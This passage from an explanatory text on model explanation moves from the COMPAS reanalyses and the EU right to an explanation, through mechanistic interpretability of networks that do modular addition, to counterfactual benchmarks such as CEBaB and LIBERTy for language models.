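This matters for ProPublica's conclusion because its regression put everyone under 25 into one group. On the curve, a 19-year-old starts from −2.08 and a 24-year-old from −2.79. Suppose that a score depends only on age, and that three-quarters of the black defendants under 25 are 19 and the rest are 24, while the proportions are reversed for white defendants. The average scores are then −2.26 and −2.62. A surrogate regression that records only "under 25" can't attribute this gap of 0.36 to age, so it wrongly attributes the gap to race.

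Race is correlated with age in the Broward data, so something similar may have happened there. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data, they also got a large race coefficient. They argue that the coefficient isn't evidence that COMPAS depends on race, because the regression handles age badly. That could produce a race coefficient even if COMPAS doesn't depend on race, but they don't show how much of the coefficient arose this way.

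Rudin and colleagues also subtracted the age curve from each of the two scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race, using four prediction methods. Including race reduced the typical error every time, but only by 1.7 to 3.2 per cent. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

This result calls for caution because prediction error is a poor guide to what a model uses. When two features usually go together, a surrogate can leave one out and lose little accuracy. Criminal history also predicted the remainder poorly, so much of the score must come from something else, or from errors in the data. The analysts didn't have the answers to the 22 items on work, education and substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues reason that these answers are highly correlated with race, so if the answers mattered a great deal, race should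 have improved the predictions more. But they couldn't check this correlation without the answers.

The age curve has a similar weakness. It depends on the assumption that at most ages, somebody in the data had the lowest-risk answer to every question. If no 19-year-old had the lowest-risk answers about work and education, the lowest score at 19 would include some points for those answers, and the effect of age would look steeper than it is. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses could be verified only by the designers of COMPAS.

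### The replies

Northpointe had already complained in 2016 that ProPublica's regressions were "misspecified". ProPublica's reporters answered in their *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they were looking for a relationship between race and high scores, and that age, sex, criminal history and later offences couldn't explain the gap. But they had shown this only for the form in which they used those factors, with age split into three groups. ProPublica mostly wrote about which defendants tended to get higher scores, while Rudin and colleagues attribute to it the stronger claim that being African American "leads to" a higher score, so Rudin and colleagues and ProPublica were partly arguing about different claims.

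Northpointe also replied to Rudin and colleagues, who quote and answer the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and said that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that COMPAS may well transform age non-linearly before adding it to the score. The reply is probably better evidence for the curve than the records are, since it comes from people who know the formula.

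Other parts of the reply count against the reanalysis. Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a clearer relationship with criminal history, so their earlier finding that criminal history hardly mattered may have come partly from using the wrong input. Northpointe also objected that the comparisons with and without age always included age at first arrest, which carries some of the same information. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

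The number of inputs and the reliability of the data were also in dispute. Many descriptions of COMPAS mention 137 variables, but equivant (Northpointe's newer trading name) states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them assess defendants' needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reports an important error in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

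### What queries could have settled

Someone able to run COMPAS could have measured the effect of age directly by submitting the same questionnaire once for each age from 18 to 70, with everything else fixed, including an age at first arrest of 18. If the score adds up separate terms, as the guide indicates, these 53 queries would give the age curve for everyone. They would also separate the effect of age from that of age at first arrest. The lowest scores in the records can't separate the two effects, because they belong mostly to people whose current age is the same as their age at first arrest.

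An analyst could use queries to measure, for example, how much the score rises when a defendant reports difficulty finding a job above the minimum wage. Queries alone wouldn't settle the question about race, because the published formula has no race input to change. To find out whether that answer raises black defendants' scores more often, the analyst would also need records of how different groups answer.

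A query could also show whether a data error caused an individual score. One person in the Broward data had 22 arrests and 40 charges but received the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and colleagues can't tell whether someone entered the wrong data or COMPAS gives these facts little weight. Running the software again with the correct record would show which.

ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues had thousands of records but couldn't run COMPAS on inputs they chose, so they didn't meet the first condition for explaining a model from outside. Defendants don't have access to the model's variables and logic, although Northpointe says the agencies that use COMPAS have full access. After a 2016 case brought by a defendant named Loomis, pre-sentence reports in Wisconsin had to include a warning to judges that the company had withheld how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores, but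 they didn't have to include the calculation itself.

Rudin and colleagues would replace COMPAS with a published model that people can check, since simple models predict reoffending about as well. People could then see how future scores are calculated, but those who already have a COMPAS score still wouldn't know how the software produced it.

### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, this right should not adversely affect trade secrets, but trade secrets don't justify refusing all information.

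Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), applied the distinction between pedagogical and decompositional explanation to the legal debate about this right. They argue that pedagogical explanations are less likely to conflict with trade secrets, because companies can provide them without revealing the model's structure. If a company sells access to a model online, outsiders might even be able to build such an explanation without the company's approval.

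Companies might worry that explanations would let a competitor rebuild the model. Edwards and Veale reply that most pedagogical explanations cover only the region around one person, so a copy made from them would work only for similar people. This is reasonable for a complicated model and a few queries, but less reassuring for a simple score that adds up separate terms. The 53 queries about age would reveal one whole term of COMPAS, and similar queries about the other answers would reveal most of the rest. Pedagogical explanations therefore keep a model secret only when someone limits the queries. Edwards and Veale cite research that reconstructed commercial models through queries, and they suggest statistical limits on how much a company explains to any one person.

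Edwards and Veale were sceptical of the right to an explanation in general. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law relies on individuals who have too little time, money and expertise to use the explanations. They also suspected that explanations might be worst for the people most likely to ask for them. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong may be an unusual case, and a simplified model tends to leave out unusual cases. They had no data on this, but the concern fits earlier evidence that a surrogate can agree with a model overall but be wrong about particular inputs. They put more hope in better design and in regulators or civil society groups that examine a whole system.

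### Counterfactuals as a remedy

Edwards and Veale describe a kind of explanation that tells people what changes in their data would have changed the decision. It avoids the problem of simplified models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) based a legal proposal on it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, arguing that such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future.

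A lender might give a counterfactual explanation such as "We refused your loan at an income of 30,000. At 35,000, with everything else the same, we would have approved it." Whoever runs the model can check this with one query. The explanation describes the model's own output rather than an approximation of it, so it can be as accurate for an unusual applicant as for anyone else.

Many changes could reverse a decision, so the explainer usually looks for the smallest. If x is the person's data, f the model and d a measure of distance, the task is to find the x′ that

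minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired output

The answer depends on how d compares different kinds of change, such as 1,000 more in income and one more year in a job. There may also be several equally small changes. At (1,0,0,0,0), the five-input perceptron's weighted sum is 6, below its threshold of 9. Switching on either x₂ or x₃ raises the sum to 10. Both counterfactuals are true, and someone who hears only one doesn't learn that the other input matters.

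A company can therefore mislead an applicant with a true statement. Suppose that either a higher income or a different address would have reversed a refusal. Knowing about the income would help the applicant get a loan next year, but they would need to know about the address to challenge the decision. The purposes that Wachter and colleagues list can require different counterfactuals for the same decision, and the company chooses which to report unless the law says otherwise.

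### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what a person can demand after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK insufficiently creditworthy.

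The rules on automated decisions covered the agency's score, even though the agency only supplied it and the operator made the refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court had already ruled in 2023 that credit scoring itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract.

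CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in the score. It went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found this explanation insufficient. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the court's decision.

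CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. The court's appointed expert said the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. CK had good reason to check, because the information CK had received indicated very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

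The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the right to "meaningful information" requires. The Court answered that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision, or state their view of it, without understanding the reasons for it.

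The Court said that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. But it must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in a way the person can understand, even if the calculation is complicated.

The Court suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and a company can produce one by querying its own model. The Court didn't require counterfactuals, however, and it left the national court to judge whether one would be enough.

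The ruling has elements of both inside and outside explanation. The Court describes a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", which sounds like an account from inside. Yet it rejects an exhaustive account of the steps and accepts a statement about how the result would vary with the data. Either kind of explanation must describe the principles "actually applied". A surrogate that relies on different data wouldn't do that, however closely it matched the company's scores.

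CK still can't submit altered data to the agency's system, so CK has to take the agency's word for any counterfactual it provides. What the agency told CK earlier suggests that its word may not be enough. The Court held that the agency must explain the difference between the actual result and the one it had reported to CK, but it did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures as a general minimum.

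The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

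This weakens the practical argument that Edwards and Veale made for outside methods, since a company can no longer use trade secrecy to keep the formula from everyone outside it. Those methods still let a company explain a decision without revealing the formula to the customer. The ruling may also make such explanations easier to verify. A judge or regulator who obtains a working copy of the scoring system, or makes the company run it under supervision, can enter CK's data with the stated change and see whether the result differs.

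## Two networks that add numbers in different ways

The people who studied COMPAS couldn't submit their own inputs, but researchers who train small networks to do arithmetic can submit every possible input and read every weight. Their work lets us see what an outside explanation leaves out even when it is complete and correct.

The task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way, with a modulus of 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, and 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. With a modulus of 59, adding 40 and 30 gives 11, the remainder when 70 is divided by 59. A network trained to add with this modulus receives two numbers from 0 to 58, scores each of the 59 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. It has only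 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so anyone who can query the network can try them all.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from the inside how one such network computes its answers. It was a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and its modulus was 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it was right only on those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it became right on nearly all the others too. ("Grokking" is the name for this kind of delayed success.)

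According to Nanda and colleagues, the network computes the sum of a and b in four steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. This network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Add the angles with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
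3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the results for the five values of k to get the score of c.

The network gets the remainder without dividing, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged. The last step matters because a single value of k hardly separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one, which scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ from one k to another, so only the correct answer scores 1 on all five.

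Cosines of this form accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, there was a clear increase in the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

### Clock and Pizza

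*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure "Clock" and reported a different one in very similar networks. The identities in step 2 multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much information it takes from each position in the input. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add with a modulus of 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which can't do the multiplication. Both networks learned the task perfectly. The paper called the constant-attention network's procedure "Pizza".

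Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a circle of 12 numbers, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the angle of the correct answer, 1. On a clock, 7 and 6 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is near the rim at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, or 30° again. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answer depends only on which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. The network can double the angle using absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

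For one circle, the two procedures give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks all the scores when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, as three sums on the 12-number circle show.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock: correct answer's score | Clock: closest rival's score | Pizza: correct answer's score | Pizza: closest rival's score |
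|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. A trained Pizza network avoids this problem by using several circles with different values of k. Zhong and colleagues' example network mainly used three, with k equal to 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 on the circle with k = 17, but it is 0.53 with k = 3 and 0.34 with k = 44.

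To test this account, Zhong and colleagues edited both networks so that only some circles remained. With one circle, the Pizza network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs and always wrong at certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, formed by the six main components of each network's representation of the numbers, the Pizza network was right on 91.4 per cent of pairs and the Clock network on 100 per cent. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

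### What the outputs reveal

Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell these two networks apart, just as they could not tell the perceptron from the network with three hidden units that matched all its outputs. The explanation "The output is the remainder of a + b after division by 59" is true of both, and an explainer can check it on all 3,481 inputs. For example, if a goes up by 1, the answer goes up by 1, or from 58 to 0. This explanation leaves out the angles and midpoints.

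If the scores are visible too, the networks are no longer the same function, and an outsider can detect the difference. Zhong and colleagues defined a measure for this called *distance irrelevance*. They take the correct answer's score for every pair and group the pairs by a − b. Then

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within the groups) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

A value near 0 means the score depends mostly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts, and a value near 1 means the difference hardly matters. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Computing the measure takes 3,481 queries and doesn't require access to the network's internals. Someone who sees probabilities rather than raw scores can't compute it exactly, but can recover the gaps between the scores. These gaps also shrink under Pizza as the inputs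 get further apart, and stay the same under Clock.

Their other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, requires access to the network's internals. It measures how similarly an answer's score responds to the same small change in the network's internal representation of a or of b. The responses should match under Pizza, which averages the two representations, but generally not under Clock. Gradient symmetricity was 99 per cent for the Pizza network and 33 per cent for the Clock network. When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance, which needs only outputs, as decisive evidence for Pizza.

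The scores are still only evidence about the mechanism, because a table of stored scores could produce the Clock pattern without adding any angles. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its pattern of scores rather than by the circuit that produces it. The circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than their worked example.

The two procedures do not cover every network that learns the task. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to full, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, possibly with hybrids in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent of one-layer models and about 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

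### Later work on the division

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe Clock and Pizza as two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each unit responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on its circle. The groups differ between circles, so several circles together single out the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues accept that the underlying circuits can be very different, so their account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' at the level of circuits.

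Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock doesn't occur in practice. They examined groups of units that use the same k in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the net inputs to these units formed the same filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas Clock would produce a ring. They also proved that a disc must appear when each unit shifts its waves for a and b by the same amount, and found that units in hundreds of trained networks came close to meeting this condition.

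The evidence for a shared disc is strong, but it doesn't show that the networks are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a small but statistically significant difference in where the units are most active, and a "very strong" one in gradient symmetricity. However, neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures separates every network with ordinary attention from every network with constant attention. A few units in the networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to a + b, as Clock requires. A shared disc doesn't by itself explain why removing circles had such different effects on the two networks.

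It is therefore safer to treat "Clock" and "Pizza" as two ends of a range than as two separate mechanisms. The circles are less disputed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats it as established that networks add numbers by rotation, and tries to explain how training produces this.

### Several internal explanations of one network

Researchers with full access to the same published networks have thus reached different conclusions about their mechanism. This could just be a mistake that more careful work will correct, but the problem goes deeper. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out networks' internal algorithms. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the results, they found several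 circuits that reproduced a network's outputs without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the internal causes of one network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. (A circuit here is a part of a network that is supposed to produce a given behaviour by itself.)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 gives a circuit with the same outputs, and so does keeping only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are equally small. Each also leaves out half of what the network does.

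We can tell which account is correct by intervening on a single unit. If X is 1 and we set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is on, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit that contains only B in the same way. Only the account that includes both units predicts all the results.

The forum series "Which Circuit is it?", which includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes attempts to choose between circuits in a trained network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of two units each. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and some of them had the same number of connections. The researchers then compared the circuits' output scores with the full network's on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10, but this didn't identify a best circuit. In a version of the network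 trained almost without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on distant ones. Interventions inside the network distinguished the circuits better.

Outside explanations of the network can still be correct. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is true on all four inputs, whichever circuit produces the output. The outputs are insufficient evidence only for the claim that one particular circuit produces them. Sometimes it is a mistake to ask which circuit does, because the network uses several pathways at once, as with A and B or the three circles of the Pizza network. But that can't explain all of Méloux and colleagues' results, since they also found different interpretations of the same circuit.

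The problem also occurs in language models, although researchers disagree about how serious it is there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and got different circuits that were not interchangeable, which is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a single analysis. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the relevant groups of units in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

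### Testing claims about internal steps

A claim about a network's mechanism has to be tested inside the network, and causal abstraction is one way to do this. It treats a simple description of the steps as a causal model. Researchers then check whether changing a step in the description has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. They usually do this with an *interchange intervention*, running the network on one input and replacing part of its internal state with the state from another input.

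A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third number. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5. The output is 9, and L3 should hold 4.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The output is 15, and L3 should hold 9.
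3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, but replace the value of L3 with the value from step 2. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

An output of 12 would count against the hypothesis. It would fit a network in which L3 holds only the first number (4 + 3 + 5 = 12) or one in which L3 holds the sum of the last two (1 + 11 = 12). Further swaps with other inputs could distinguish these two networks, but ordinary queries couldn't, because both, like the hypothesized network, would give the correct sum for every input.

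*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the hypothesis agree. It is like fidelity, but it measures agreement about internal changes. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and still score below 100% on this measure. The lab also treats methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as LIME, as a special case of causal abstraction with two variables, the input and the output. On this view, outside and inside explanations are both causal and differ in which variables they include.

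Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one. Researchers have to choose which parts of the network to match with which steps, and the number of possible matches is enormous. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but cites Méloux and colleagues' argument that it is not sufficient.

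The result also depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the network combines the two inputs into one internal state and reads the answer from it. Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks would pass, because replacing the whole state after the attention step with the state from another pair would produce the other pair's answer. A more detailed hypothesis might be that the state contains the sum and nothing about the difference. Swapping the states for 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 should then leave every score unchanged, but in a Pizza network with one circle, the correct answer's score for 10 + 3 would rise from 0.26 to 0.97. This difference in detail is one reason McCracken and colleagues can describe a single algorithm where Zhong and colleagues describe two.

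### When the mechanism matters

Anyone who wants to edit a network, repair a fault in it, or make it smaller without damaging it needs to know something about its mechanism. Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks add correctly, but keeping only one circle made the Pizza network fail when its inputs differed by certain amounts, while the Clock network's errors didn't depend on the difference. No one could have predicted this from a description of the networks' answers.

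Knowing the mechanism can also help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the loss on pairs outside the training data stayed flat from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, even though the method of adding angles was already forming. Nanda and colleagues could track this by measuring how well the network would do with only its five main frequencies. They found those frequencies by studying the network's internals, but computed the measure from its output scores, where the same five frequencies are visible. An outsider with all the scores might also have noticed the change, but only if they knew what to look for.

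Failures on untested inputs are a similar case. With a modulus of about a million, there would be a trillion pairs, too many to test. Someone who knew that a network used Pizza would test pairs whose two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on several circles at once, which a random sample could easily miss. But this only helps if they have the right mechanism, and the dispute over Clock shows how hard that can be to establish even in a very small network. An outsider who sees the scores could also search for pairs where the correct answer is barely ahead, without a theory of why.

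Queries alone can answer many other questions, such as whether the network adds correctly, whether swapping a and b ever changes the answer, and what the answer would have been for a different b. Describing the circles would make these explanations longer but no more accurate. Even a prediction based on the mechanism, such as that the network fails on nearly opposite pairs, needs to be checked by submitting those pairs.

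## Editing text to find what changes a language model's answer

With the networks that add numbers, an explainer can change one of the two inputs and leave the other as it was. A language model takes a text, and people want explanations in terms of what the text conveys, such as whether a review praises the food or whether a CV belongs to a woman. An explainer can change such a concept only by changing the words, and the new words may also be longer, warmer or more formal than the old ones. So for text, the hardest of the five conditions for explaining a model from outside is to change what the explanation names without changing anything else that affects the output.

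### The effect of a concept

The effect of a concept C on a model is the average difference between the model's outputs on paired texts that differ only in C:

effect of C = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is one of n texts, xᵢ′ is the same text with C changed, and f gives the model's output. This is the average causal effect from the perceptron example, but for a concept instead of an input.

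Suppose that a model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a restaurant. The scores below are invented.

| Review | Predicted stars (invented) |
|---|---|
| The soup was cold and bland, but our waiter was kind. | 2.5 |
| The soup was hot and tasty, and our waiter was kind. | 4.2 |
| The soup was hot and tasty, the best I've had all year, and our waiter was kind. | 4.7 |
| The soup was hot and tasty, the same one my sister ordered, and our waiter was kind. | 4.2 |

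The plain edit, which also changes "but" to "and" because the contrast is gone, raises the score by 1.7 stars. Adding "the best I've had all year" brings the rise to 2.2 stars. The extra 0.5 could come from the added length, but stronger praise is the more likely cause, because adding a remark of the same length about the writer's sister doesn't raise the score further. Whether the extra 0.5 counts as part of the effect of food depends on what the explainer means by "positive". If the plain edit raises the scores of three other reviews by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.5 stars, the average effect over the four reviews is 1.3 stars.

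### CEBaB: people edit restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built *CEBaB* (2022), a large collection of such pairs, to test explanation methods. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each: food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might have to make a review negative about the food, or remove any opinion of it, while leaving the rest alone. Five people labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. This confirms that the target changed, but not that everything else stayed the same, so *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) fairly calls the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals".

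With these pairs, Abraham and colleagues could measure what changed the star rating predicted by BERT, a small language model they had trained for this task. They could also compare the effects on BERT with the effects on people who rated the same kinds of pairs.

| Change from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's rating (stars) | Effect on people's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
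| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT ranked the four aspects as people did but gave more weight to service and ambiance.

The explanation methods had to predict each change in the model's output without seeing the edited review. A method's error was the average distance between its prediction and the real change:

error = (1/n) × Σ distance(real change, predicted change)

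Each change is a list of five numbers, one per star rating, so Abraham and colleagues measured distance by direction, by size, and by both together.

A simple baseline with no access to the model's internals did best. To predict how better food would change the model's output for a review, it compared that output with the output for a different review that had the desired combination of aspects. Among the methods that read the model's weights, TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse. INLP, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation, tied with the baseline at predicting the direction of the change.

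The comparison between outside and inside methods was uneven because the baseline had both the direction of the aspect's change and a classifier's labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP had neither, so INLP did well with less information.

### Counterfactuals from a language model

Paying people to edit thousands of texts is expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead asked a language model to change the concept while keeping other specified concepts fixed. They also tried matching, which searches existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits because it doesn't require generating new text.

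On CEBaB, counterfactuals written by ChatGPT had an average error of 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples. The average error was 0.52 for the best matching method, 0.58 for the earlier baseline, and 0.66 for a randomly chosen text. Averaging over ten counterfactuals or matches reduced every method's error.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement for a faithful explanation, called *order-faithfulness*: a method should score one change higher than another if and only if that change has the larger effect on the model. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement on average. A method that uses only observed data can fail, because a hidden common cause can reverse the order of two effects without changing the data. This generalizes the earlier problem of x₂ and x₄.

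The proof assumes, however, that the model's expected output on an approximate counterfactual equals its expected output under the real intervention. It therefore supports the approach but can't show that any particular editor is reliable. If ChatGPT adds extra praise whenever it makes the description of the food positive, the assumption fails and the ranking may be wrong.

### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a causal model

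CEBaB's reviews are short, and its reference answers depend on how people edit the reviews. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with an explicit causal model. Its three datasets contain CVs, interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, and descriptions of medical symptoms. The texts average over 300 words.

For a CV, equations that include random values determine the applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes. GPT-4o then writes the CV from these attributes, a template and a description of the applicant's background. To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one attribute, recompute the attributes that depend on it while keeping the random values fixed, and have GPT-4o write the CV again.

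This benchmark reversed the earlier ranking.

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Correct order on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals from a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the average agreement on which of two changes has the larger effect, where 1 is perfect. The written counterfactuals did about as well as guessing. The best of the matching methods judged similarity with a network trained on the task that the explained models performed. Its error was 0.16 for one model trained on that task but 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not.

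LEACE, which removes a concept from a model's internal representation, was tested only on the symptom data and only with open-weight models. Its error was 0.65, close to the 0.67 for written counterfactuals and well above the 0.36 for the best matching method. Outside methods therefore perform best on both benchmarks, though a different method leads on each.

Toker and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because methods score better on CEBaB when they imitate human editing. A result from Gat and colleagues supports this explanation. The most accurate editor they tested on CEBaB, with an error of 0.28, was a small model trained on CEBaB's own human edits.

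But the two benchmarks also measure different effects. In LIBERTy, the equations can change an applicant's education and work experience when the applicant's gender changes, and the measured effect includes those changes. An applicant who asks whether the model would have scored the same CV differently with a man's name on it wants to exclude them. A language model that edits the CV has no way to predict how the equations would change the work history, so its edits can fail on LIBERTy and still answer the applicant's question correctly. GPT-4o may also change unrelated wording when it rewrites a CV, and LIBERTy counts any resulting difference as part of the effect.

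The pairs also show how strongly each model responds to demographic details. Changing the gender or age in a CV affected GPT-4o's output less than the outputs of three models trained on the task. Toker and colleagues suggest that the training GPT-4o received from its developers reduced this sensitivity. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any other model did.

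### When an edit changes too much

The main objection to all this work is that every edit changes more than one thing. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) states the problem formally by dividing a text into the "focal" language under study and the "non-focal" remainder. Nobody can measure the remainder directly, so analysts approximate it. If they leave out something relevant, such as tone, they may attribute its effect to the focal language.

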